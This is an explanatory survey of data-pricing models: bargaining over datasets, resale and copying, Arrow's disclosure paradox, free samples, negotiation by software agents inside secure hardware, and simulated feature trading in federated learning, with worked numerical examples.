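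Ali and colleagues prove that a seller cannot do better in any Markovian equilibrium, where behaviour depends only on who holds the data and not on past payments. Prices fall towards zero as soon as two parties hold the data. Even if the price would stay at 1/2 when A left B to the group, A and B would trade immediately, because they could share a gain of 1, while B would expect to gain only 1/2 by waiting for the group. With ten buyers, the group earns at most about 1/2, compared with 5 if nobody could resell.

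### Payment before anyone receives the data

The group can earn more by collecting money before it releases the records. In the prepay equilibrium, the group accepts an advance payment from only one of the two companies. If A pays, the group withholds the records from A until B has bought them for 1/2. The group and B then compete to sell to A, which gets the records for almost nothing.

Company A's advance payment buys only the right to go second. This right is worth about 1/2, because the company that doesn't prepay has to pay 1/2 for the records. Only one company can have the right and both want it, so the group can charge almost its full value. The group therefore earns about 1/2 from each company, as it would if resale were impossible. With more buyers, all but one prepay.

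A 2020 draft by Ali and colleagues achieved the same result with worthless tokens. The seller issued one fewer token than there were buyers, and a token showed that its holder had paid. Later versions replaced the tokens with payments that everyone can observe.

The table gives the group's total earnings from both companies, valued at the time of its first deal.

| Arrangement | m/r = 10 | m/r = 100 | Very frequent meetings |
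|---|---|---|---|
| Companies cannot resell | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Resale, group sells to whichever company it meets | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Resale, group sells to A first | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Resale, one company prepays | 0.77 | 0.97 | 1 |

The group has no reason to release the records early, because that would end the demand for prepayment, so the scheme does not rely on a threat of punishment. But the companies must be able to see how many others have paid, and Ali and colleagues suggest a public blockchain for this. They point out that a blockchain contract could not ban resale, because holders can pass copies to each other privately.

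In practice, it would be hard to persuade a data buyer to prepay. The buyer would have to pay about half of what the data is worth to it, without any contractual claim to the data, and trust that competition between later sellers will push the price close to zero.

### Prices in a network of possible trades

Polanski represents the possible trades in a market as a network, in which a link between two parties means that one can pass a copy of the data to the other. When a ban on resale is enforced, the network is a star with the seller at the centre. A licence that lets every buyer copy and distribute the data links all the parties to each other.

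Each linked pair trades at the asymmetric Nash solution. A party's disagreement payoff is what it would end up with if this pair never traded but the others did. This payoff is zero for both sides if no other pair can trade. Polanski proves that these rules produce a single set of prices in any network, and that the order of trades doesn't affect anyone's payoff.

A buyer gets the data for free if at least two of its neighbours already have the data or can obtain it without going through that buyer. The buyer can wait until both neighbours have copies and let them compete to sell to it. The table applies this to one seller and two buyers who each value the data at 1, with equal bargaining weights.

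| Possible trades | A pays | B pays | Seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller with A, seller with B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Seller with A, A with B | 0.75 | 0.5, to A | 0.75 |
| All three with each other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, resale helps the seller because A can sell to B, which the seller cannot reach itself. The data is worth 1.5 to A, including the 0.5 that A will earn from B, and the seller gets half of this value, 0.75.

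*Bottleneck links, essential intermediaries, and competing paths of diffusion in networks* (Manea, 2021) extends this kind of analysis to several sellers and to buyers with different valuations. Manea calls a link a bottleneck if some buyer could not get the data without it, and redundant otherwise. Sellers earn money only on bottleneck links, so they have a reason to cut redundant ones. In densely connected networks, few links are bottlenecks, so sellers earn little without legal protection against copying.

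Sellers can also lose control of the network when buyers choose their own links. If A and B each pay the seller, they would both gain by connecting with each other. Polanski finds that, without externalities, the only stable network is a line in which each holder sells to one other party. The original seller earns less than 1 in this network, however many buyers there are, but would earn 5 from ten buyers if resale were banned.

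A seller who benefits when others use the data may still prefer free copying. Suppose each of three buyers values the data at 1, and each buyer's use is worth 1.5 to the seller. Under a resale ban, the Nash price is −0.25, so the seller pays each buyer 0.25 and gains 3.75 in total. If everyone can copy from everyone, the price is zero and the seller gains 4.5. Polanski suggests this may apply to advertising and open-source software.

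### How the two models treat delay

Polanski assumes that time has no cost and that every pair that meets will trade, so if everyone can trade with everyone, all prices are exactly zero, including the first. Ali and colleagues assume that delay has a small cost and let the parties decide whether to trade. In their model, prices approach zero after the first sale, but the seller can still earn 1/2 by refusing to deal with any buyer except one. The seller cannot do this in Polanski's model because it cannot refuse a willing buyer.

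Because of Polanski's assumption, the model predicts a single price in every network. The model of Ali and colleagues has several equilibria, because the group can favour either company, favour neither or collect prepayments. Like Li's model of repeated offers, it therefore does not determine a single price.

The freedom to refuse a trade seems more realistic for data sales. Polanski acknowledges that the forced trades can be irrational. For example, a seller would have to supply a buyer even if the sale cost the seller more than the buyer gained.

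### Laboratory tests of the resale prediction

Hanaki, Kayaba and colleagues (2024), in *Two experiments on trading information goods in a network*, tested whether the possibility of resale lowers prices. In the first experiment, 141 students played in groups of three. One participant held a good worth 100 to each of the other two. The computer chose a pair at random, and both members simultaneously named a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the average of the two prices. After each failed attempt, there was a 10% chance that the game ended.

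| Sale | Predicted price | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| First, resale impossible | 42.3 | 52.4 |
| Last, resale impossible | 50 | 49.3 |
| First, resale possible | 31.4 | 53.9 |
| Last, resale possible | 15.4 | 47.3 |

Allowing resale lowered the last price by only about 2 points and slightly raised the first. Practice did not bring prices in the resale games much closer to the prediction. The original seller's earnings fell from 102 to 79 when resale was possible, mostly because the first buyer made some of the last sales. The theory predicted a fall from 92 to 39.

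The first buyers may have acted sensibly. Waiting saved them little because the last price stayed high, and they could hope to profit from resale. Hanaki and colleagues calculate that, given the last prices participants paid, a first price of up to about 65 would have been reasonable.

A second experiment, with 156 participants, used an open auction to strengthen competition. Allowing resale lowered the last price from 43.9 to 29.7, still far above the predicted zero. The first price was about 62 whether or not resale was possible, although the theory predicted 10 with resale and 55 without it. This time, first buyers paid more than later prices justified.

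These experiments never had more than two sellers, so they provide little evidence of how far prices would fall in a large market. They do suggest that the possibility of resale may lower a data seller's first price less than the theory predicts. They also cast doubt on the prepay equilibrium, because the right to buy second is worth little if the last buyer still pays almost half of the value.

### A seller that cannot promise to stop selling

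In Liu and colleagues' model, contracts stop buyers from reselling the data, but the seller can sell it again and cannot promise to withhold it from their rivals. The seller makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so there is no Nash bargaining.

A contract might bind the buyers but not the seller for two reasons. First, a seller can disguise a second sale by renaming the dataset, combining its variables or adding a little noise. Second, if the seller breaks a promise to many customers, each may wait for another to sue, whereas a seller has a strong reason to sue a buyer that resells.

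In the model, firms compete in pairs that change at random each period. The data lowers a firm's costs but raises its profit only if its current rival lacks the data. If a firm earns 1 per period when it alone has the data, its expected profit per period is 1 − s when a share s of all firms has the data.

If the seller could commit to a number of copies, it would supply half of the firms. Each would earn 0.5 per period, and with a discount factor of 0.9 each would pay 5 for permanent access. But once those firms have paid, the seller can profit by supplying more, even though the extra copies reduce the value of the data to the firms that bought earlier.

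Buyers anticipate this dilution. With the same discount factor, the seller sells to 24% of the remaining firms in each period. The first customers would pay 7.6 each if they expected no further sales, but they pay only 2.4, and the price falls by 24% every period. In total, the seller earns 48% of what it could earn with commitment. If the discount factor is 0.99, it earns only 18%, because patient buyers care more about future dilution.

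A subscription solves this problem. Customers pay for access in each period and can see how many subscribers there are. A seller that adds too many subscribers loses money, because all of them will pay less. It therefore does best by supplying half of the firms in every period, and earns as much as it would with commitment, minus the cost of setting up the service. This can also benefit consumers, because a seller that earns more from its data has more reason to invest in quality.

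The model predicts one-time sales when the seller needs cash quickly, when there are few potential buyers and when the data loses its value fast. Liu and colleagues checked these predictions on their Datarade sample:

- A seller with two rounds of venture funding was about 6.5 percentage points less likely to offer a one-time purchase than a seller with one round.
- Products whose data aged fastest were about 17 points more likely to offer a one-time purchase.
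- Subscriptions and other licences were more common for products that interested more competing firms.

These correlations fit the model but do not prove that fear of dilution explains the contracts. Some buyers subscribe because they need regular updates. To reduce this problem, the test of ageing excluded products that sellers update at least daily, which left 709. Many sellers offer both kinds of contract, which the basic model predicts only in a borderline case.

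### What licence terms and access control would have to achieve

The price of 60 for the hospital records is based on the assumptions that the drug company cannot expect to get a cheap copy from someone else and that the records will stay worth 100 to it after the sale. Licence terms and access control would have to ensure both.

To prevent cheap copies, the seller must control everyone who holds the records, including contractors and partners, because one unauthorised seller is enough to create competition. A ban on resale must also cover altered copies, which are equally hard to identify whether a reseller or the original seller holds them. Technical limits can help, and Manea mentions digital rights management, encrypted copies for buyers that would otherwise compete with the seller, and restrictions on sublicensing. A hospital group could also keep the records on its own computers and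 let the company run its analyses there.

A simple extension of the model shows how well such controls must work. Suppose that the company values the records at 1 and can buy from the group at any time at price p. A reseller turns up on average k times a year. When one does, it and the company split the p that the company would save, so the company pays p/2. The chance of a cheap copy is therefore worth k/(k + r) × (1 − p/2) to the company today. The company can keep talking to the group while it waits, so this amount is its disagreement payoff. The Nash price is then

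p = r / (2r + 1.5k)

The table uses a discount rate of 10% a year. In the last column, the records also lose about 60% of their value each year, which has the same effect as a discount rate of 100%.

| Average wait for a reseller | Price if the data keeps its value | Price if the data ages quickly |
|---|---|---|
| No reseller ever | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 years | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 10 years | 0.29 | 0.47 |
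| 1 year | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 1 month | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Even a small chance of a leak considerably lowers the price of data that keeps its value. Data that loses value quickly needs much less protection, because a late copy is worth little. The laboratory results suggest that real prices would fall less than this.

The records stay worth 100 to the company only if the group limits its own later sales. A promise to one exclusive licensee is easier to enforce than a promise to stop at five customers, because each of the five can leave the lawsuit to another. A subscription removes the need for a promise only if access ends when the payments do. If the company can download the records in the first month and keep them, the group has in effect sold them for one month's fee.

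If the controls are weaker than this, the price formula can still apply with different inputs. V should be the value of the records given how many others are likely to have them, and dB should include the value of the chance to buy a cheaper copy. For example, if that chance is worth 70 to the drug company, the surplus shrinks from 80 to 10 and the price falls from 60 to 25.

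## Models of a buyer who cannot inspect the data before paying

In the models so far, the drug company has some idea of what the records are worth to it. In practice, it may have little idea until it has inspected them, and once it has, it may no longer need to buy them.

### Arrow's disclosure paradox

Arrow (1962) observed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that buyers do not know the value of information until they have it, and by then they have acquired it without paying.

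In the price formula, inspection raises the buyer's disagreement payoff. Suppose the hospital group sends over the full file and cannot stop the company from using it. The company now has the value of 100 whether or not it signs, so dB rises from 0 to 100. It can also use the records while the talks continue, so the 100 belongs in the disagreement point and is not just an outside option. The group has already spent its 20 on preparing the file, so c is now 0. The surplus is 100 − 0 − 0 − 100 = 0, and the Nash price falls from 60 to 0, where it stays for any bargaining weights. The group loses the 20 it spent. If it foresees this, it never shows the file, and a deal with a surplus of 80 does not happen.

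A partial leak lowers the price in proportion to the value leaked. If the group shows an extract that costs almost nothing to prepare, and the company can get a fraction r of the full value from it without buying the dataset, the price is 60 − 50r. An extract worth 30 to the company lowers the price to 45, as a substitute dataset worth 30 would.

Arrow added that there would be no problem if the seller could keep property rights in the use of the information. Non-disclosure agreements are meant to provide such rights, but the seller has to notice the misuse, prove it and go to court. Suppose the group shows the full file under an agreement that makes the company pay the full 100 if the group can prove misuse, which it can do half of the time. If the talks fail and the company misuses the file, each side ends up with 50 on average, so a deal creates no surplus and the price is 50. That is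 10 less than the price without misuse, even if going to court costs nothing.

### Buying without looking

Arrow suggested that a buyer who cannot inspect information might pay according to the average value of similar information in the past. Suppose the records are equally likely to be worth 100 or 40 to the company, and only the hospital group knows which. The company values them at 70, so the Nash price is 45. If the company could tell them apart, the price would be 60 for good records and 30 for poor ones.

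*Conditional Recall* (2025) traces the paradox to the buyer's inability to forget and describes the result as adverse selection. Sellers of the best information get a bad deal at the average price and leave, which lowers the average. This is probably less of a danger for data than for used cars, because a sale costs the seller so little. A hospital group with good records would rather take 45 than nothing. It would leave only if selling good records did it some other harm, such as strengthening a competitor. If that harm came to 55, its reservation price would be 75. The company would pay at most 70, so only poor records would reach the market. Good records would go unsold even though they are worth 25 more to the company than the sale costs the group.

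### When a demonstration helps the seller

A data seller can also show what the data does without handing it over, for instance by running an analysis on its own computers while the buyer watches. *Bargaining over Data* (Ray, Menon and Mookerjee, 2020) studies a negotiation in which neither side is sure what the data is worth to the buyer. The paper adapts a generalisation of Nash bargaining to determine when the seller should give a demonstration first.

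They find that a moderately valuable outside option can make a demonstration profitable for the seller even if the buyer does not underestimate the data. One possible reason follows from the ordinary price formula. In the table, the records are equally likely to be worth 100 or 40, neither side knows which, and a demonstration reveals their value without giving the company anything it can use. The cost of a sale is 20, bargaining weights are equal, and the group's alternative enters the formula as a disagreement payoff.

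| Group's alternative | Group's expected gain without a demonstration | Group's expected gain with one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 20 | 35 | 35 |
| 30 | 40 | 42.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 57.5 |
| 70 | 70 | 72.5 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 |

If the alternative is worth 20 or less, the two sides trade whatever the demonstration shows. The demonstration is equally likely to raise or lower the price by 15, so the group gains nothing from it on average. If the alternative is worth 80 or more, the group takes it whatever the demonstration shows. Between those values, the group can use the demonstration to decide whether to sell to the company or take the alternative. Under the outside option principle, the pattern is the same, but the demonstration helps the group when the alternative is worth between 10 and 40.

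A seller has a more direct reason to demonstrate the data when the buyer undervalues it. If the buyer thinks the records are worth 60 when they are worth 100, the Nash solution gives a price of 40, and a demonstration that corrects the mistake raises the price to 60.

Ray and colleagues find that when the seller has an outside option and the buyer underestimates the data, a demonstration can rescue a negotiation that would otherwise fail. Suppose the group has an alternative worth 40, so that it needs at least 60, and the company thinks the records are worth only 50. The talks fail. If a demonstration shows the company that the records are worth 100, the surplus is 40 and the price is 80. Ray and colleagues also find that correcting the buyer's bias can make it worthwhile to add information that reduces the remaining uncertainty.

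If demonstrations are costly, the seller may do best with a partially informative one. In the table, a full demonstration costing 5 would not be worthwhile for a group with an alternative worth 30, but a cheaper one that settled part of the question might be. Ray and colleagues also find that demonstrations can lessen the effects of cannibalisation, in which one source of sales reduces another, but only up to a point.

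### Free samples

A sample differs from a demonstration because the buyer usually keeps it, which lowers the value of the remaining data. Suppose a buyer wants to estimate an average, and its expected squared error is 100 divided by the number of records it has. If it starts with 1 record, buying 99 more cuts the error from 100 to 1. If the seller first gives it 9 of those records as a sample, the error falls to 10, and buying the other 90 cuts it only from 10 to 1.

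*Providing Data Samples for Free* (Drakopoulos and Makhdoumi, 2023) confirms this reasoning for buyers who want a precise estimate. But the seller can earn more by giving away samples first than by selling everything in one round if the buyer starts from a mistaken estimate and needs the data for a business decision, such as setting a price without knowing how customers will respond. Presumably the samples show such a buyer how much it needs the rest of the data.

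Samples can also signal quality. *Data Evaluation*, by Zheng, Tian and Li, studies a data seller that competes with the buyer in a product market after the sale. The seller charges the most the buyer will pay, so there is no bargaining over the surplus. Only the seller knows whether its data has high or low value. If the buyer also knew, the seller would give no samples, because each one reduces what the buyer will pay for the rest.

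When only the seller knows the quality of the data, a seller with a good file has to give away enough of it that a seller with a poor file would gain nothing by copying the offer. Suppose a good file is worth 100 and a poor one 40. The seller with the good file gives the buyer a sample worth 60 and charges 40 for the rest. A seller with a poor file would also receive 40 by copying this offer, but it can get 40 by selling its file honestly. Both sellers therefore receive the same payment, and the seller with the good file gives away the entire 60 that its higher quality adds.

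Without samples, the good seller can signal its quality by selling only part of its data, which a seller with poor data would not find worthwhile. Zheng and colleagues show that samples lead to a larger sale at a higher price but lower the good seller's total profit, because it loses the advantage over the buyer in the product market that partial selling lets it keep. Both kinds of seller may prefer that the buyer not know the data's quality. If half the sellers are good, a buyer that cannot tell them apart will pay up to 70 for a full file, and both kinds would rather have 70 than 40. These results assume that the two firms' products are not too similar.

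An evaluation-only licence lets the buyer test a free sample but not use it, which removes the seller's loss from giving data away. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) shows that sellers may still refuse to give samples. In its model, several data sellers decide how many free records to offer before they know how good their data will be for a particular buyer. The buyer estimates the variance of each seller's data from the sample and then runs an auction. It buys from the one seller with the lowest product of estimated variance and cost, after adjusting costs to allow for sellers exaggerating them.

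A seller with poor data risks losing the auction if it gives a sample, and a seller with good data may win but sell fewer records. The number of records the buyer orders is proportional to the square root of the estimated variance, so if a good sample cuts that estimate to a quarter, the buyer needs only half as many records from the winner. For any number of sellers, some parameter values therefore allow an equilibrium in which nobody gives samples.

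For any fixed parameters, though, once there are enough sellers, every seller gives the largest sample allowed in the only equilibrium. With that many sellers, a small difference in perceived quality decides who wins, so a seller that gives a smaller sample will almost certainly lose. In simulations, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also found equilibria with samples of intermediate size, and several equilibria can exist for the same parameters. The model assumes that sellers cannot pick their best records for the sample, which a buyer in a private negotiation would have trouble checking.

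### Bargaining inside secure hardware

Arrow's paradox would disappear if a buyer could look at the data and then forget it. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, propose to achieve this with software agents that negotiate inside a trusted execution environment. This is secure hardware that hides the data it processes from outsiders, including the two parties.

The information is worth v to the buyer. Only the seller knows v, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller could earn a fraction a of this value on its own. Without protection, the buyer could take whatever it saw without paying, so the seller shows nothing and earns av, and the buyer earns 0.

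With protection, the negotiation proceeds as follows:

1. Both sides agree to delegate the talks. If either refuses, they are back in the situation without protection.
2. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the information.
3. The seller's agent shows the information to the buyer's agent inside the secure environment.
4. The agents bargain over a price, and each one either accepts or leaves.
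5. If both accept, the hardware releases the information to the buyer and the payment to the seller at the same time. If either leaves, it deletes everything.

The agents apply the Nash bargaining solution. The seller's disagreement payoff is av and the buyer's is 0, because deletion leaves it with nothing. They maximise (P − av)(v − P), which gives

P = av + (v − av)/2 = v(1 + a)/2

so the seller's share of the value is (1 + a)/2. If v = 0.8 and a = 0.3, the share is 0.65 and the price is 0.52. The surplus is 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56, and each side gains half of it. The seller ends up with 0.52 instead of 0.24, and the buyer with 0.28 instead of 0.

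This formula assumes that the seller gives up its own use of the information when it sells, so it fits an exclusive sale better than an ordinary sale of data. A hospital group that licenses its records can go on using them, so it earns the 0.24 with or without the deal, and that amount cancels out. The price is then half of 0.8, or 0.40. The price is also 0.40 if the 0.24 is only an outside option. The price is 0.52 if the sale destroys the seller's own income from the data, for instance because the buyer becomes a competitor, or if that income arrives during the talks and ends with the sale.

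The buyer could also use the budget as a tactic by giving its agent only 0.30. The seller would earn 0.24 alone, so it would be better off accepting, and the buyer would gain 0.50 instead of 0.28. Stephenson and colleagues answer that the seller could release less of the information for the money, or that the two sides could inspect each other's budgets beforehand. In their mechanism, the seller's agent also refuses any offer below its Nash share. But programming an agent to refuse 0.30 when the alternative is 0.24 is itself a commitment, which brings back the many equilibria of Nash's 1953 game.

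### How much value the hardware can protect

Secure hardware sometimes fails, and the companies that run it could break into it themselves. Stephenson and colleagues therefore split the secret between several providers, so that at least k of them must collude to read it. If the providers are caught, each pays a penalty C. Each act of tampering has a chance p of being noticed, so k independent acts have a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^k. Collusion does not pay as long as the value of the secret is at most

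kC × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

In one intermediate line, the paper gives the chance of detection as p^k instead, which does not lead to this threshold. That expression would also imply, implausibly, that larger conspiracies are harder to detect.

Their estimate uses five providers, three of which must collude, and p = 0.005. They assume that conspiracies attract attention, so three colluders are as likely to be noticed as nine independent ones, a 4.4% chance. They value the whole market for such services at 37.5 billion dollars and assume that a provider caught cheating loses its one-fifth share, or 7.5 billion. The threshold is then about 1 billion dollars.

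Stephenson and colleagues call these assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the result is sensitive to them. If the three acts of tampering are independent, the threshold falls to about 340 million dollars. If p is ten times smaller and the other assumptions stay the same, it falls to about 100 million dollars. Most data sales are worth far less than this. But a provider that broke its own hardware might be able to read many customers' data at once, and their combined value could exceed the threshold even if no single dataset's value did. The penalty also does not deter an outside attacker with no business to lose.

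If a secret is worth more than the threshold, the seller can show only part of it. Suppose a file is worth 3 billion dollars, the threshold is 1 billion and a = 0.3. The seller shows a part worth 1 billion, receives 0.65 billion for it, and earns 0.6 billion by using the rest itself. The total of 1.25 billion is more than the 0.9 billion it would earn without a sale. This approach suits data better than most inventions, because a seller can divide a file by records or by years.

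### Agents that make mistakes

Stephenson and colleagues also consider agents that make errors. The seller's agent can err only by showing too little, which shrinks the surplus but gives the seller no reason to avoid the mechanism. The buyer's agent aims to pay the seller's share, s = (1 + a)/2, of the value, but a random error between −E and E changes its offer. If the error is negative, the seller's agent rejects the offer and the deal fails. If it is positive, the buyer overpays, though never by more than its budget allows. The budget is s, the price of the most valuable information. For errors no larger than s, the buyer's average gain works out at

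(1 − s − E)/4 + E²/(12s)

The first term is the buyer's gain without a budget cap, and the second is the amount the cap saves the buyer. With a = 0.3, the buyer breaks even at E = 0.35 without a cap and at about E = 0.46 with one. Both errors are large compared with the average price without errors, which is 0.325.

Stephenson and colleagues conclude that a buyer can tolerate errors slightly larger than the entire value of the information. This is true only if the seller's share is below 6/11, which requires a to be below 1/11. With a = 0.3 and errors as large as in that calculation, the buyer would lose about 0.05 on average, so it would not take part.

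Half of all deals fail however small the errors are, because the seller's agent rejects any offer below its full share. This cuts the buyer's average gain from 0.175 to about 0.09. The buyer can avoid most of this loss by adding a margin to its offers. With errors of up to 0.05, adding 0.05 to every offer makes every deal succeed and raises the buyer's average gain from about 0.075 to about 0.125. A margin does not raise that gain when errors are very large and the seller's share is above one half.

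### Can an agent judge what data is worth?

The mechanism works only if the buyer's agent can tell what the information is worth. An agent that sees everything can notice problems the buyer didn't think to ask about, which is an advantage over cryptographic methods that prove single facts about a hidden file. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of a buyer who receives proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, and is then sent an elephant. Similarly, a buyer of patient records could receive proof of their number and age but not think to ask whether half of them came from the same clinic.

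An agent that sees the records still has to know what the drug company would do with them. The company could load its own models into the secure environment, train them on the records and measure the improvement. This test would cost money before any deal, and it would miss uses the company had not thought of.

There is some evidence that language models can inspect written information on a buyer's behalf. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a simulated marketplace where agents inspect information, decide whether to buy it, and forget what they don't buy. Inspection led to better results, although the models showed biases that caused irrational choices. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) extends such a protocol by letting the inspecting model consult the market for further information, which another model inspects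 in turn. Later experiments address the separate question of how well language models bargain over the price.

The error model assumes that mistakes are random, average out to zero and do not depend on how complex the information is. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that more complex inventions might cause larger errors. A data seller also controls what the buyer's agent reads and has a reason to present the data in ways that make the agent overpay. A budget cap limits how much the buyer can lose, but the seller still has that incentive.

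The seller's agent must also judge whether to trust the hardware. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) has a language model act as the inventor's agent and decide what technical information to disclose. An agent that wrongly distrusts the hardware will disclose too little and reduce the surplus, while one that trusts a fake environment will give the data away. The hardware can show the buyer's agent the records, but not what the seller would earn without the sale, so every seller has a reason to overstate a.

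### What the buyer keeps after deletion

The buyer's disagreement payoff is 0 only if the buyer is left with nothing useful when talks fail. If it instead keeps a fraction r of the value v, the price becomes v(1 + a − r)/2. For v = 0.8 and a = 0.3, the price is 0.52 − 0.4r.

| Fraction of the value the buyer keeps | Price | Buyer's payoff if the talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
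| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

At 0.7 the surplus is gone, and the seller does no better than it would alone.

Some information leaks before the talks start. The hospital group has to say something about its records to interest the drug company, and that description may itself be valuable. Stephenson and colleagues point out that news of a successful nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes during the Second World War, even without any details. Similarly, a drug company that hears that a competitor's compound failed in 5,000 patients may not need the records.

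The agent's report can also leak information. If the agent returns only "deal" or "no deal", the company learns little, but it also cannot check whether its agent judged the records well. If the agent explains that it refused because the records showed no effect in older patients, the company learns the finding without paying for it. The risk is probably smallest for data that is valuable in bulk, such as images for training a model, because a short message can convey little of it, and largest for data whose value lies in one or two results.

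## Simulated negotiations over real datasets

The examples so far assume a value for the data, such as 100 for the hospital records. Several research groups have instead measured that value by training models on real datasets with and without the data for sale, then had computer programs negotiate the price. Because the programs follow rules their designers wrote, the simulations show how those rules work with real data, but not whether real traders would follow them.

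### Paying for a gain in accuracy

Cui, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Bargaining-based Approach for Feature Trading in Vertical Federated Learning*, study vertical federated learning, in which two organisations with different data about the same people train a model together without exchanging their raw data. Commercial banks, for example, use it to add outside data to their fraud models. The data buyer knows the outcomes the model should predict and has some of the features, which are the columns of a dataset. The data seller sells additional features in bundles.

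This arrangement avoids part of Arrow's paradox, because the buyer can measure what a bundle adds before paying for it, while the features stay with the seller. The measure is the performance gain

G = (M − M0) / M0

where M0 is the accuracy of the buyer's own model and M the accuracy of the joint one. An improvement from 70% to 77% is a gain of 0.1.

The buyer makes all the offers. Each quote has three parts: a payment rate p, a base payment P0 and a cap Ph. The seller answers with a bundle, and the two sides train a model on it. If they then agree, the buyer pays

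min(max(P0, P0 + pG), Ph)

With p = 10, P0 = 1 and Ph = 3, the buyer pays 2 for a gain of 0.1 and 3 for any gain of 0.2 or more. It still pays 1 if the bundle makes the model worse. The buyer values each unit of gain at u, so its net profit from a gain of G is uG minus the payment.

For each bundle, the seller has private minimum terms: a lowest base payment and a lowest rate. It ignores bundles whose minimum terms the quote does not meet. From the rest it picks the one whose gain comes closest to (Ph − P0)/p without exceeding it. That ratio is the gain at which the payment reaches the cap, and a seller that supplied more would earn nothing extra. Six cases decide whether the talks go on. The seller applies these three when it receives a quote:

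1. If the quote meets the minimum terms of no bundle, the talks fail.
2. If the chosen bundle's gain is within a small tolerance of (Ph − P0)/p, the seller supplies it and the sale goes through.
3. Otherwise the seller offers the bundle and the talks continue.

The buyer applies the other three after training on the bundle:

4. If the gain is below P0/(u − p), the buyer would lose money, and the talks fail.
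5. If the gain reaches (Ph − P0)/p, less a tolerance, the buyer pays and the sale goes through.
6. If the gain lies in between, the buyer makes a higher quote.

Case 4 is there to stop the seller from offering poor bundles while it waits for a better quote.

### What the equilibrium proof establishes

Cui and colleagues call a quote an equilibrium price if it satisfies

(Ph − P0) / p = G

Suppose the buyer quotes p = 10, P0 = 1 and a cap of Ph = 5, and the best bundle on these terms has a gain of 0.2. The buyer pays 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3, which is below the cap. If the buyer had set the cap at 3, the seller would have offered the same bundle for the same payment. The same reasoning applies to any quote, so for a buyer that wants a particular gain, quotes that satisfy the condition are weakly dominant, meaning that they never do worse than the alternatives.

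This result is much weaker than Rubinstein's because the condition does not determine the price. For a gain of 0.2, the condition holds both for a base payment of 1 with a rate of 10, which costs the buyer 3, and for a base payment of 10 with a rate of 20, which costs the buyer 14. The seller's minimum terms and the way the buyer searches for a quote that meets them determine the payment.

The proof also takes the seller's rule as given, so it doesn't establish whether a seller could earn more by overstating its minimum terms or by turning down a quote that meets them. Cui and colleagues also assume that the features are genuine and that the buyer reports the gain honestly. They list the second assumption as a limitation, since a buyer could understate the gain to pay less, and suggest having a trusted third party measure it.

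The case with known gains requires a third party to train a model on the bundles before the negotiation starts. This may be a lot of work, since the seller in one of the datasets has 19 features, which can form more than 500,000 bundles.

### One hundred runs on three datasets

The experiments used three public datasets covering 891 passengers of the Titanic, 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan and 48,842 people from a census. The task was to predict who survived, who would default and who earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Cui and colleagues split the features of each dataset between the buyer and the seller, trained random forests and small neural networks, and ran every negotiation 100 times.

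They compared their rules with two variants that each removed one side's strategy. In one, the buyer raised its quote arbitrarily and ignored the equilibrium condition. In the other, the seller offered a random bundle from those whose minimum terms the quote met. The full rules gave the buyer a higher net profit and a larger gain in accuracy than either variant. The buyer that raised its quote arbitrarily took longer to agree and sometimes overpaid. The seller that chose at random usually ended the talks early by offering a bundle so poor that the buyer walked away under case 4. Neither variant is a strong baseline, and the comparison leaves out every established bargaining solution, including Nash's.

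In the table on bargaining costs, the headings for payment and net profit appear to be swapped, since on the Titanic data the buyer seems to earn 2.93 and pay 170. In the table that compares known and estimated gains, some row labels appear out of order. The row labelled as the cap gives 0.37, which is impossible because it is less than the base payment of 1.33. Under the payment rule, with a rate of 9.22 and a gain of about 0.173, the buyer owes 1.33 + 9.22 × 0.173, or about 2.92, which appears two rows below the one labelled as the cap. So the seller receives about 2.92 and the buyer keeps about 170.

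### How far the payments are from the Nash price

The same table also shows how much the final quote exceeded the seller's minimum terms, so one can calculate the surplus and the Nash price. The figures below are for random forests with known gains.

| Dataset | Value of the gain to the buyer | Least the seller would accept | Payment | Nash price with equal weights | Seller's share of the surplus |
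|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 172.9 | 2.85 | 2.92 | 88 | 0.04% |
| Credit cards | 5.5 | 1.39 | 1.42 | 3.4 | 0.8% |
| Census | 2.4 | 1.75 | 1.76 | 2.1 | About 2% |

The seller gets almost nothing beyond its minimum, although Cui and colleagues describe the outcome as a win for both parties. The price formula would need a bargaining weight of about 0.0004 to reproduce the Titanic payment.

This follows from the rules, under which the buyer starts low and raises its quote only until it meets the seller's minimum terms, and the seller never makes a counter-offer or holds out for more. In the reverse game, where only the seller makes offers, the seller takes the whole surplus. A seller that noticed that the buyer stops at its minimum terms would overstate them. If the Titanic seller had asked for ten times its true minimum, it would have received about 28.5, and the buyer would still have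 kept about 144, provided the buyer's budget allowed that payment.

The size of the Titanic gap also depends on the value the designers chose for a unit of gain to the buyer. The reported profits imply a value of about 1,000 on the Titanic and credit card data and about 80 on the census data. A lower value on the Titanic data would have shrunk the surplus and brought the Nash price closer to the payment. The datasets determine how much a bundle improves accuracy, but not what that improvement is worth in money.

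### Bargaining costs and estimated gains

Every round requires the two sides to train a model, so Cui and colleagues also added costs that grow linearly or exponentially with the number of rounds. Higher costs usually led to earlier agreement on a worse bundle. On the census data, a high linear cost ended the talks after one round, with a gain of 2.1% instead of 3.0%.

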